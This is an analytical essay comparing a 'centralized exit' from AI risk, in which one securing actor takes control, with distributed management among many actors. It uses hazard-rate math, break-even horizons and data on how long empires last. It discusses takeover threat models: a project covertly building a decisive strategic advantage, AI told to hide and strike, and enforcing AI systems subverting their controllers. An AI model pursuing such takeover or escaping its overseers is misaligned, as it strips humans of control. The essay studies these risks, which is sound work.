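# Would putting one actor in charge end AI risk? The ways a centralized exit can fail, and how it compares with distributed management

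## What is a centralized exit, and what does the reply to its supporters say?

Many researchers think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe from which humanity would never recover. An AI system might pursue goals its makers never intended, a state or terrorist group might use one as a weapon, or rival developers might neglect safety to get ahead of each other. People who propose ways to survive these dangers disagree about how many actors should control the technology.

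Some people want to end the danger of an AI catastrophe by giving a single actor, such as a government or a trustworthy AI system, enough control to stop anyone from causing one. Others would leave power with many companies, states and AI systems, which check one another and deal with threats as they arise. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Naam (2026) calls these visions "Singleton" and "Plural" and defends the plural one, arguing that concentrated power lay behind some of the worst catastrophes of the last century.

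Supporters of central control object that a world of many actors may hold the risk down for a while, but would have to keep doing so every year, and one bad year is enough for disaster. The reply is that nobody stays in charge forever either, and that whoever holds control can lose it, or keep it and use it badly. This reply can mean two quite different things, and only one of them is easy to defend.

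### Exits, and who could carry one out

An exit from AI risk is a change in the world after which the chance of an AI catastrophe is permanently negligible. *AI governance needs a theory of victory*, a post on the LessWrong forum, calls such a state an "endgame" and draws a parallel with nuclear weapons. Soon after their invention, proposals included an international moratorium on developing them and a monopoly that one state would enforce alone. BlueDot Impact's *Goal*, a short strategy note, sets the slightly lower bar that AI risk should be negligible indefinitely, or at least long enough for humanity to plan its future.

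A *centralized exit* relies on enforcement by one actor that gains enough control to prevent any AI catastrophe from then on. This *securing actor* could be an AI system, a state, a company or an international body. Not every exit needs somebody in charge. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) sorts the ways humanity might survive into four: the science proves too hard, humanity bans the research, powerful AI systems have goals that lead them to leave people alone, or people can reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. In the first case, there is nothing to enforce.

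The actor in charge could be an AI system. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) imagines a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human) that people would barely notice. It would enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, and leave the rest of life alone. For this to go well, the machine must be aligned, meaning it has the goals people would want it to have. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) argues that the team that knows how to align the machine must also finish before everyone else, so it gives up as much safety as it must to win the race and hopes the remaining safety is enough.

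*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes a scenario in which a state takes control. One country's AI project leads, and the other countries do not seriously sabotage it because they are content with the concessions they have received. The project uses the extra months to improve its systems in secret until it has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody can resist it. Its leaders then shape the rest of history. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note by the research organisation Forethought, says such a winner could automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm every other military power without bloodshed, and use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop others from building superintelligence. The note labels all this speculative.

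A company could in principle do the same. By default its AI would answer to the chief executive or the board, and a chief executive with such a system might outwit the board or ignore it. Forethought still rates a company the least likely candidate, because the government of the country where it is based starts with far more force, can monitor the company, and can take it over.

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* also describes a world authority. In this scenario, the nuclear-armed states agree to move all frontier AI development into one complex of data centres, with inspections strict enough to show that no member is secretly gathering power or copying the models. In time, they build a superintelligence there together. The paper classifies the scenario as "multipolar" because no nation dominates, but it is still a centralized exit if one jointly run project controls all the AI that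 matters.

### Bostrom's singleton

Bostrom calls the general case a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. He says a singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. He uses "agency" very broadly, to cover a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a moral code whose followers favoured one another until no one gained by rejecting it. A singleton can contain any number of agents with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does.

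All singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which each party does what suits it and everyone ends up worse off, as in an arms race. Bostrom says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. He worries that a bad one would have no neighbours to help correct its mistakes. When one state adopts a ruinous economic system, its rivals overtake it, its people emigrate, foreign technology seeps in, and reformers can point to a neighbour who does better. A good singleton might reduce this hazard by deliberately keeping a variety of societies inside itself. Bostrom also warns that building a singleton by force, against powerful opponents, could be costly and dangerous. The *entry risk* is the chance that the attempt itself causes a catastrophe, through war, haste or a misaligned AI.

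A securing actor need not be a full singleton. It has to control dangerous AI, but it could leave taxes and borders alone. However, to prevent every AI catastrophe *from then on*, it has to outlast its enemies, so it needs something close to a singleton's power to fend off threats to its own position.

Whether a singleton would last is a factual question about institutions and machines, which the definition doesn't settle. By definition, a singleton can suppress all threats to itself, but an actor that loses this power next year simply stops being a singleton. *Paths to singleton* nevertheless accepts that permanence follows from the definition. It says that a world of several powers can turn into a singleton, but that "singletons are always stable". Bostrom is more careful. He thinks a singleton *might* be perpetually stable, if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies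 allow it to keep internal challengers from emerging. The reply disputes the claim that a singleton would be permanent.

### Why prevention might have to reach everyone

In a later paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argues that the world may one day need such control. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody knows how to put a ball back.

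Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Suppose the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in the 1930s that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Secrecy or a ban on physics would fail because other physicists would find the trick too, and confiscating every piece of glass would hardly be possible. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to what he calls the apocalyptic residual, people who would carry out mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people, and threats of punishment would not deter them. Even if persuasion halved their number, this kind of risk might fall by only 5 or 10%, because the technology might need only one user.

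The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing highly illegal things, the world cannot reliably solve its gravest coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives, some of them apocalyptic. "Devastation" here means at least the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

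The hypothesis leads to two remedies, one within states and one between them. Within states, Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software classifies what each wearer is doing, and officers review anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. If one person can kill billions, a single country that refuses to watch its citizens puts all the others at risk, so somebody must be able to compel that country. A remedy is also needed between states because governments themselves may have strong incentives to do something disastrous. Bostrom's example from AI is a race to superintelligence, in which the leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. Under the hypothesis, the remedy could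 be a world government or a single superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

Bostrom treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He presents the argument as one consideration in favour of stronger control and declines to say where the balance lies. The drawbacks he lists include a world government becoming a single point of failure and a tyrant later switching on a surveillance system built for emergencies. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and pointed to the downsides of relying too much on governance. The argument also shows only that incomplete prevention fails when one small actor can destroy civilization, not that complete prevention would stay complete, and this gap matters more here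 than either doubt.

### The objection to distributed management

*Distributed management* means keeping AI risk low indefinitely through many independent actors, none of which controls the rest. The objection to it is that a yearly risk that always stays above some fixed level, however small, makes catastrophe nearly certain over a long enough time. The forum post *What is existential security?* quotes an example from *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which a risk of 1% per century gives humanity another 100 centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has already survived.

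This argument depends on the risk staying "above some fixed level". If the risk keeps shrinking fast enough, the total can stay well short of certainty. For example, in the economic model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), risk can rise and later fall as richer societies choose to spend more on safety. So the objector has to explain why the risk from AI would not dwindle in a world of many actors.

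Cappelen and colleagues offer one explanation. Safety measures depend on bottlenecks that can fail, such as a human who must approve dangerous actions or a shutdown switch. AI systems also keep gaining new abilities, and sometimes an ability will arrive before anyone knows how to make it safe. Over thousands of years, enough of these dangerous intervals would destroy humanity even if safety were ahead most of the time. They explicitly apply this argument to a world in which several misaligned AI systems fail to destroy humanity because they are in stable conflict with one another.

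*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* gives a different explanation. It assumes that AI systems do follow orders, so the danger comes from the number of people giving them. Anyone with a self-improving AI could tell it to hide, build up its strength and strike, and whoever does this first probably wins. The post concludes that a handful of governments with such systems could coexist for some time "but not indefinitely". It notes that the nuclear standoff is fairly similar and has held so far, with only nine participants. A commenter pointed out that if the first to attack wins, a well-meaning first mover could also shut down all its rivals, so central control should be easier to achieve than the post suggests. The post answers that such a move may still be bloody, and that the worst actor may be the one willing to make it.

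But Cappelen and colleagues direct the argument from bottlenecks at human oversight of powerful AI in general, not at the number of actors. The reply starts from the observation that a world authority would also have human approvers and shutdown switches.

### The reply, premise by premise

Set out in steps, the reply runs like this:

1. If the yearly chance of catastrophe never falls below some fixed level above zero, catastrophe is almost certain in the long run.
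2. Under distributed management, the yearly chance never falls below such a level.
3. A centralized exit protects people only while the securing actor keeps the power to prevent AI catastrophes and uses that power well.
4. Every year there is some chance that this stops being true, and that chance never falls below a fixed level either.
5. When it stops being true, the old danger returns or the failure is itself a catastrophe.
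6. So a centralized exit is also almost certain to end in catastrophe in the long run.

Premises 1 and 2 come from the supporters of central control, who therefore have little reason to object to them. Premises 3, 4 and 5 are new, and they rest on four ways a securing actor can fail. In *decay*, it loses the ability or the will to enforce, though no one has taken it over. In *capture*, a person or a narrow group takes control of it, openly or in secret. In *subversion by AI*, the AI systems that do the enforcing stop serving the people who are meant to control them. In *lock-in* of bad values, the actor survives and enforces exactly what it set out to enforce, which turns out to be terrible. Lock-in here means a large and lasting reduction in the range of possible long-run futures.

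An institution that decays easily would protect the world poorly, but it would also struggle to keep terrible values in place for a million years. Anyone who assigns a high probability to decay should therefore lower their estimate of permanent tyranny, at least somewhat. Decay would also be less bad than permanent tyranny, which would rule out another attempt. After decay, the world would be back where it was before the exit, possibly after several safe centuries, and somebody may try again.

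Supporters of central control will mostly want to deny premise 4. They can say that security technology will keep improving, so the securing actor's chance of failing will shrink toward zero. That may be true, but defenders of distributed management can say something similar about premise 2. In the passages quoted in *What is existential security?*, Ord points out that better understanding and lasting institutions lower the risk in many later centuries at once, so a constant effort might keep reducing the risk. He doesn't assume a single ruler. Either side can escape the conclusion if it shows, rather than assumes, that its own risk keeps falling.

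The *modest version* of the reply is that the objection about accumulating risk applies to both central control and distributed management, so by itself it gives no reason to prefer a centralized exit. The *strong version* is that central control is no safer than distributed management. People easily make the mistake of moving from the modest version to the strong one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that distributed management carries a 1% risk of catastrophe per century, that a securing actor, once in place, carries a 0.01% risk, and that neither figure ever falls. Both are then almost certain to fail eventually, so the modest version is true. But distributed management lasts 100 centuries on average, and the securing actor lasts 10,000. Over the next thousand years, the risk is about 9.6% under distributed management and about 0.1% under the securing actor. The strong version is therefore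 false in this example, by a factor of nearly a hundred. It would be true if the two figures were swapped, and the modest version would still be true as well.

So the strong version needs another premise, that over the relevant period the entry risk and the *residual risk* (the chance of catastrophe that remains after the exit has been achieved) are together at least as large as the risk of carrying on with many actors. A list of ways rulers fail doesn't establish this, however long it is.

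The draft essay *The polarity problem* shows how much the choice between one superintelligence and many depends on the chance that a system is aligned. With one superintelligence, the chance that things go well is roughly the chance that it is aligned, so if that chance is 10%, humanity's prospects are about 10%. If there are many superintelligences and a tenth of them are aligned, humanity has powerful advocates and can join coalitions, as small states do. The essay judges this the safer world. That is a decent argument for the strong version as long as the estimate is near 10%. If the chance of alignment is 99%, a single system leaves a risk of about 1%, and a world with many rival superintelligences would be safer only if its risk were lower than that.

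### Armstrong's comparison

Stuart Armstrong's forum post *Singleton* was an early attempt to treat one-world government as a question of how large its risks and benefits are. Armstrong argues that a single government would help with most large risks. The danger of nuclear war would fade, the world would have one strategy for pandemics, and workable rules for AI and synthetic biology would at least become conceivable. He makes an exception for a stable world tyranny with future surveillance technology, which would itself be an existential catastrophe because it could permanently cut off humanity's potential without killing anyone. The question is therefore whether a world government would remove more risk than it would add through possible tyranny.

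Armstrong uses this framing to rule out a very common kind of argument in the debate. People often propose features that would make a world government safer, such as complete transparency. But even if a transparent world government (A) is better than a secretive one (B), that doesn't show how either compares with having no world government (X). Transparency only matters to the decision if A is better than X and X is better than B, and showing this means answering two hard questions instead of one. The same problem applies to arguments against central control. Proving that one securing actor would be worse than another doesn't show how either compares with distributed management.

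Both quantities in the comparison are uncertain. A commenter under *Singleton* objected that Armstrong had taken the benefits for granted. The commenter argued that a world government would inherit today's secessions, revolutions and terrorism, and that wars between states would probably return as fights between interest groups inside one state. On the risk of tyranny, Armstrong offers what he admits is only an informal reading of history. Dictatorships don't seem very stable to him. Regimes seem most likely to get worse just after a dramatic or violent transition, and severe declines seem unlikely after the first few generations of leaders. He adds that a world government would lack the outside rivals that may have pushed past regimes to reform. If his reading is right, much of the tyranny risk falls in the early decades, while the risk of carrying on with many actors recurs every year.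 Comparing the two risks therefore requires choosing a time period.

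## How can a one-time exit be compared with a risk run every year?

Comparing a danger that comes mostly at the start with one that recurs every year requires expressing both as the total chance of catastrophe by a given date. Nobody has measured the rates involved, so the numbers in the examples are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

### From a yearly rate to a total

The *hazard rate* is the chance per year that something fails, given that it has not failed yet. The chance that it fails at some point during a period is 1 - exp(-H), where H is the sum of the hazards over that period and exp is the exponential function. H is not itself a probability, because it can exceed 1. A hazard of 1% a year for 200 years, for example, gives an H of 2. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year, which makes H 0.12 and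 the chance of catastrophe about 11%.

Small risks add up quickly when they recur. Gan studies a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk that each leading AI company may run, for example at 1% a month. A company that stayed at that cap would run a cumulative risk of about 21% over a two-year transition and 70% over ten years.

Under distributed management with a constant hazard rate h, the hazards add up to hT after T years, so:

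total risk = 1 - exp(-hT)

If h is 0.002, or 0.2% a year, the total risk is 18% after 100 years and 63% after 500. A constant rate also gives a world a half-life, like a radioactive isotope. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same mathematics to AI agents that fail partway through long tasks, and finds that an agent has an 80% chance of success on tasks only about a third as long as its half-life. At h = 0.002 the half-life is about 347 years, but the chance of survival drops below 80% after 112 years.

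### Adding up the risks of an exit

The risk of a centralized exit depends on four numbers. The entry risk is e, and b is the chance that the securing actor has bad values from the start, which itself counts here as a catastrophe. Once in place, the actor fails at a rate of d per year, and a share f of its failures are catastrophic.

To come through safely, the world must survive the entry (a chance of 1 - e), end up with an actor whose values are acceptable (1 - b), and then avoid every catastrophic failure for T years (exp(-fdT)). Multiplying these gives the chance of survival, and the total risk is whatever remains:

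total risk = 1 - (1 - e)(1 - b)exp(-fdT)

This formula uses a simplification that favors the centralized exit. When a securing actor fails without causing a catastrophe, the world returns to distributed management and its yearly hazard h, but the formula has no term for that hazard. In effect, it assumes that the actor is back in charge immediately, with no added risk.

### The break-even horizon

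The *break-even horizon* is the number of years after which the exit has the lower total risk. At that point both arrangements have the same chance of survival:

exp(-hT) = (1 - e)(1 - b)exp(-fdT)

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for T gives:

T* = -ln[(1 - e)(1 - b)] / (h - fd)

The numerator is the exit's initial danger, and the denominator is how much the exit reduces the hazard each year after that. If fd is at least as large as h, the exit doesn't reduce the yearly hazard, so there is no break-even horizon.

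Suppose e and b are both 0.1, d is 0.001, f is 0.5 and h is 0.002. The chance of getting through the exit is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the exit starts with a 19% risk. This adds 0.21 to H, as much as 105 years of distributed management would. Afterwards, H grows by 0.0015 less each year under the securing actor than under distributed management, so it takes about 140 years (0.21 / 0.0015) to offset the initial risk.

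| Years from the start | Total risk, distributed management | Total risk, centralized exit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 21% |
| 100 | 18% | 23% |
| 140 | 24% | 24% |
| 500 | 63% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 51% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 99.5% |

So two people can agree on every fact here and still disagree about what to do. Someone who cares mainly about the next century should prefer distributed management, while someone who cares about the next five centuries should prefer the exit.

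The break-even horizon is quite sensitive to the inputs. If the chance of bad values is 0.3 instead of 0.1, it rises to about 308 years. If h is 0.001, it rises to about 421 years, because the securing actor now lowers the hazard by only 0.0005 a year. If d were 0.005, the hazard from the actor's catastrophic failures alone would be 0.0025 a year, more than the hazard the actor was meant to remove.

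Correcting the simplification about harmless failures makes little difference at first. If every such failure permanently returns the world to a hazard of 0.002, the exit's total risk at 500 years is 41% rather than 37%, and the break-even horizon moves from 140 years to about 145. The gap between the corrected and simple estimates grows with time because nearly every securing actor eventually fails in some way. After 2,000 years, the total risk is 84% with the correction and 70% without it. Somebody could attempt a new exit after the old one failed, but that attempt would bring its own entry risk and its own chance of bad values.

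### How large could the entry risk be?

An entry risk of 10% may be far too low. In a worked example, the AI Futures Project puts the chance of an irreversible loss of human control at 75% if AI development runs at full speed for a year and a half. That period runs from the full automation of software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If a securing actor could gain control only by racing through it, e would be 0.75 and the break-even horizon would be about 990 years.

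But that calculation counts the whole danger as a risk of the exit. Under distributed management, several companies might race through the same period and face a similar risk at the start. If both arrangements had to survive the same 75% risk, it would cancel out of the comparison, and the example's remaining 10% chance of bad values would give a break-even horizon of only 70 years. The comparison should therefore include only the extra entry risk, which is the danger that the attempt to take control adds to the risk that already existed.

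Gan distinguishes between *state hazard*, the danger of having a model of a given ability in the world, which builds up with time, and *step hazard*, the danger of training a stronger one, which builds up with progress. Slowing down adds months of state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, unless people use the extra months to learn how to make the next step safer. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8% when a company puts all its computing power into safety research before developing its models on the usual schedule.

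An actor with enough of a lead to pause could therefore have a much lower entry risk than one that has to race. If e were 0.08, the example's break-even horizon would be about 126 years. Gan's 8% depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured, and the scenario's starting figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. The scenario also allows a delay of only about a year, because a rival might overtake the company after that.

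### What if the yearly risk falls?

If the hazard stays constant above zero, neither approach can provide lasting safety, as the last row of the table shows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state the exact condition: the chance of surviving forever is above zero only if the sum of the hazards over all future time is finite.

Catastrophe under distributed management is eventually certain unless the annual hazard h keeps falling fast enough. Suppose h starts at 0.002 and shrinks by 2% a year. The hazards over all future years then add up to 0.002/0.02 = 0.1, so the total risk never exceeds about 10%, which is less than the 19% risk the centralized exit in the example carries from the start. If h instead shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of years, it still approaches zero, but so slowly that the sum grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain.

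Even a decline much slower than 2% a year would keep distributed management ahead in this example. If the securing actor's risk of catastrophic failure stays at 0.0005 a year, distributed management is ahead at every horizon as long as h falls by more than about 0.4% a year, which means halving about every 175 years. If h falls by 0.3% a year, the exit is ahead from about year 217 to about year 786. By year 786, the hazard under distributed management has dropped well below the securing actor's own.

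These results are unfair to the exit because they let only distributed management improve. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that institutions built on advanced AI could, with high probability, pursue fixed goals for millions of years, which would put d close to zero. With d at zero and h constant at 0.002, the exit's total risk would stay at 19% and the break-even horizon would be 105 years. If the rates on both sides fell by 2% a year, total risk would level off at just under 10% for distributed management and about 21% for the exit.

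The disagreement depends largely on how long the dangerous period would last without an exit. Suppose some future technology will make AI catastrophes impossible, whoever is in charge. If it arrives in 100 years, the exit in the example was a mistake, because its total risk by then is 23%, compared with 18% under distributed management. If it arrives in 300 years, the exit was worth it, because its total risk is 30%, compared with 45%. People who expect good defences within a few generations should be much more reluctant to attempt a centralized exit than people who expect the danger to last a thousand years, even if they agree about next year's risk.

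### What if nobody knows the rate?

A single best guess for h can be badly misleading. Suppose h is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.01. The average is 0.00505, and a world with that rate would have only an 8% chance of surviving 500 years. But the true chance is 48%, roughly half of 95%, because a world with the low rate has a 95% chance of surviving that long and a world with the high rate almost certainly perishes.

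When the annual risk is uncertain, one should average the chances of survival under each estimate. Averaging the annual rates instead gives a much lower chance of long-term survival. *Extinction risk and longtermism* illustrates this with two published estimates. The economist Nicholas Stern used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, and Yew-Kwang Ng thought this at least ten times too high. Someone who finds both equally credible should use a rate much closer to Ng's for the far future. Over 5,000 years, averaging the chances of survival at 0.1% and 0.01% a year gives about 31%, while using the average of the two rates gives about 6%.

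Uncertainty about the yearly rate also makes the estimated hazard fall as years pass without catastrophe, even when the true rate is constant. In the even-chance example, the estimate for the first year is 0.00505. After a century without catastrophe, the low rate is more likely than the high one, and the estimate is about 0.0028. After five centuries, it is below 0.0002.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) calls this a classical result in demography and shows how it affects research on AI agents. Some analysts had concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it has been working on a task, but the same data could arise if each task had a constant hazard that differed from task to task. Similarly, a long record without an AI catastrophe would be good evidence that the world had been fairly safe all along, but weak evidence that anyone was making it safer.

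Uncertainty about the annual risk changes the comparison with an exit. At 500 years, the exit in the example has a 63% chance of survival. If we use the average rate, distributed management has an 8% chance, and the exit stays ahead permanently. If we treat the rate as uncertain, distributed management has a 48% chance at 500 years and moves ahead after about 1,200 years, because the low rate of 0.0001 is below the securing actor's own rate of 0.0005.

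The securing actor's failure rate is at least as uncertain, however. Suppose there is an even chance that its catastrophic failures never happen and an even chance that they come at 0.001 a year, which averages the same 0.0005. The exit then offers the better chance of survival from about year 54 onward. Over very long periods, almost all of each arrangement's chance of survival comes from the possibility in which its annual risk is lowest. So a defender of either arrangement gains more from a credible argument that its annual risk might be close to zero than from a slightly lower average.

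### Thorstad's argument about present danger

Supporters of a centralized exit often say that the danger today is very high and that the whole future depends on getting past it. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that these claims are harder to reconcile than people think, because a future that starts with high risk is astronomically valuable only if the risk soon drops to a very low level and stays there.

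In Thorstad's simplest model, every century of human existence is equally valuable and carries the same risk, r, of extinction. The future is then worth (1 - r)/r centuries on average. With a risk of 20% per century, that is four centuries, and with 0.1% it is nearly a thousand. Halving the risk in this century alone adds half a century's worth of value whether r is 20% or 2%, because when r is higher, halving it removes more danger but protects a future that is shorter on average.

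The way out is what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, that risk is high now but will fall sharply if humanity gets through a dangerous period. Thorstad models this with a risk of 20% per century during the perils and calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth. The cut is worth 16 centuries of human life if the perils last two centuries and the later risk is 0.1% per century. It is worth only 1.6 centuries if the later risk is 1%, and 2.8 if the later risk stays at 0.1% but the perils last ten centuries. So the value is large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low.

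In the earlier example, the hazard of 0.002 a year under distributed management is about 18% per century, close to Thorstad's pessimistic figure, and gives the world another 500 years on average. The securing actor's hazard of 0.0005 a year is about 5% per century. Allowing for the dangerous start, the exit gives the world about 1,600 years on average, which is more than three times as long but far short of the millions of years people usually have in mind. The securing actor would have to be fifty times more reliable to bring the risk down to 0.1% per century. Defending an exit because it would open up an astronomically long future therefore requires a much better securing actor than defending it only as an improvement on distributed management.

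Thorstad considers an idea related to putting the world under one authority, that humanity might become safer by becoming more unified. A government with 5% of the world's population would be responsible for twenty times as many people if it became part of a single world actor. For India and China, which each have over 15%, the increase would be less than sevenfold. Thorstad concludes that unity could make reducing existential risk at most twenty times more important to those in charge, which is far less than the hypothesis requires.

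This seems right about motives but incomplete about power. Two countries that both want to avoid a catastrophe may still race towards one because neither trusts the other to stop. A securing actor would end the race even if it cared no more about the future than they did. Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI could end the perils by putting civilization under a single entity able to manage existential risks, saying it raises too many questions for one paper. *High risk, low reward* therefore identifies what supporters of an exit have to show but does not test whether they can show it.

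The main objection to Thorstad's argument is that the time of perils hypothesis can matter even if it is improbable. Even a 1% chance that risk will fall to almost nothing may account for most of the expected value of the future, for the same reason that the lowest possible rate dominates when h is uncertain. Thorstad has replied that a low probability still weakens the case for protecting the far future. Giving the hypothesis a probability of one in 100,000 makes that case 100,000 times weaker, and other doubts may weaken it further.

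Estimates of that probability differ widely. Carl Shulman thinks the rate of existential catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives. The EA Forum's *Time of perils* lists his reasons. He expects cheap detection and sterilization to protect people from engineered diseases, and small local supply chains to make societies easier to rebuild. He also expects aligned AI to block threats from misaligned AI, and AI police systems to enforce the same treaties for billions of years. *Charting the precipice* (Bernard 2023) quotes him as putting the chance of reaching such a robust state above 50%.

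Bernard is much more doubtful. He breaks one influential version of the hypothesis, in which aligned AI ends the perils, into 18 premises and suggests that one could reasonably give the whole a low probability, perhaps below 1%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Bernard's premises include moral claims and claims about how good the future would be, as well as the claim that AI could lower other risks and keep them low. A reader could reject several of those premises and still expect the hazard rate to fall.

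Most of Shulman's reasons also don't depend on a single ruler. Many independent countries could install disease detectors or build local supply chains. Permanent treaty enforcement most resembles a centralized exit, though several powers might run it jointly. So Shulman's list is an argument for falling hazard rates in general. It favours an exit only if central control would bring these protections much sooner, or if a world of many actors would fail to adopt them.

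### Would richer societies buy more safety?

Thorstad accepts that a steadily falling hazard would have much the same effect as an end to the time of perils, but asks why it would fall if technology drives risk and is advancing rapidly. The most developed answer comes from economics. In a 2020 paper, Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity may be advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety.

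The model divides workers between producing consumer goods and producing safety. Risk rises with consumption and falls with safety. As people get richer, another unit of consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they move workers into safety. Under some conditions, risk climbs for a while and then falls towards zero. But if a bigger economy raises risk strongly and research soon yields little, Aschenbrenner found that an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable.

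Thorstad objected that consumption is the wrong cause to blame for the risk. People who worry about AI and engineered diseases think the danger comes from new technology, and buying fewer goods wouldn't make AI safe. Safety technology can be dangerous too. Methods for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send them towards it, so some researchers would rather not develop them. The enforcement systems of a centralized exit might have the same problem.

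In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 model, technology is the source of danger, and they believe the model answers the objection about consumption. The hazard rate is a constant times A^α x^β, where A is the level of technology, which grows at a steady rate, and x is the share of possible consumption that people enjoy. The rest, 1 - x, is what they give up for safety, through direct spending or bans on risky products. The exponents α and β measure how strongly the hazard responds to technology and to restraint. The model requires β to be larger than α, so that a society can always use its new wealth to lower the hazard without consuming less than before.

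A planner chooses x at each moment to get the best balance of consumption and survival. At first the planner gives up no consumption, and the hazard rises with technology. Later the planner gives up more and more, and the hazard falls. Whether it falls fast enough to leave a real chance of surviving for ever depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually shrinks by a roughly constant percentage each year, which is fast enough. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow. If γ is below 1, the hazard levels off above zero.

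Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate this with γ = 1.5 and economic growth of 2% a year, both central estimates from the research literature. Their hazard starts at 0.1% a year, a figure they take from Stern. It rises for about 25 years and then falls, eventually by about 0.4% a year. In this simulation, the chance of surviving all human-caused existential risks from now on is about 65%.

Suppose distributed management followed that path, with a total risk of about 35% over all future time. The centralized exit from the earlier example would do better if the securing actor never failed, since its total risk would stay at 19%. But if the actor had a constant 0.0005 chance of catastrophic failure each year, the total risk would pass 35% after about 440 years and keep climbing. Distributed management that slowly gets safer can therefore have a lower total risk than a securing actor that starts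 out reliable but never improves.

In the same model, whether freezing technology makes the world safer depends on where the danger comes from. If existing technology is dangerous, a freeze keeps the hazard at today's level for good, and catastrophe becomes inevitable. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a setback that returns the world to 1924. The yearly danger might be lower, but people would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again, and with enough repeats one of them would go wrong. If the danger comes only from *developing* new technology, complete stagnation is the safest path. In a December 2025 version, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive, because some risky technology already exists. A securing actor that banned only dangerous AI research would avoid much of this problem, as long as research on defences could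 continue.

The most serious objection to these growth models is that they rely on good policy. Thorstad points out that safety is a global public good. Every country benefits when one pays for it, so each would rather leave the cost to the others. Politicians also face elections every few years and have little reason to think about people who will live centuries from now. Trammell and Aschenbrenner caution that they assume optimal policy, and that actual policy failures could weaken or even reverse their conclusions about policy and faster growth.

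This objection matters for the choice between one actor and many because the model assumes a single planner who weighs everyone's survival, and distributed management has no such planner. If twenty equally large countries each made their own choices and counted only their own twentieth of the loss, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula, with the simulation's settings, would give a long-run hazard about eleven times as high. The hazard would still fall by about 0.4% a year, but very little of the 65% chance of survival would be left.

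That is a good argument for coordination. A central authority that counted everyone's losses would solve the problem, but so would a treaty that made the twenty countries share the cost of safety. A securing actor controlled by a small group might count only that group's losses, which could be far less than a twentieth of the total.

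## How long could a securing actor last?

The comparisons so far used an invented value for d, the chance per year that a securing actor fails. No securing actor has ever existed, so the closest evidence is how long empires, states and rulers have held on to power. Empires have lasted two or three centuries on average, and rulers far less. Some researchers think this record is a poor guide to the future, because advanced AI would remove what used to bring regimes down.

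### Do states get weaker with age?

In 2011, Samuel Arbesman studied the lifespans of 41 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* gives their mean lifespan as 220 years. The lifespans roughly followed an exponential distribution, as they would if an empire's risk of falling did not change with its age. An empire that had already lasted 300 years was about as likely to fall in the next decade as one that had lasted 30.

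Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the past 5,000 years and found the same pattern, with a mean lifespan of 298 years and a median of 210. The Pandyan dynasty in southern India and Elam in what is now Iran each lasted around 2,000 years, while the Third Reich lasted only a few. A statistical test found no significant departure from a constant hazard, though Ciliberti points out that this doesn't prove the hazard was constant. There was also little warning of collapse, since empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their full size and stayed there until the end.

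Marten Scheffer and colleagues reached a different answer in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023). They studied 324 states from before 1800 using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to measure how the risk of death changes with age. The risk that a state would end rose steeply for about 200 years and then levelled off, but a person's risk of dying keeps doubling every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). That is why so few people live past 100, while a few states have lasted for millennia. A second database, of 291 societies, gave similar results, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024).

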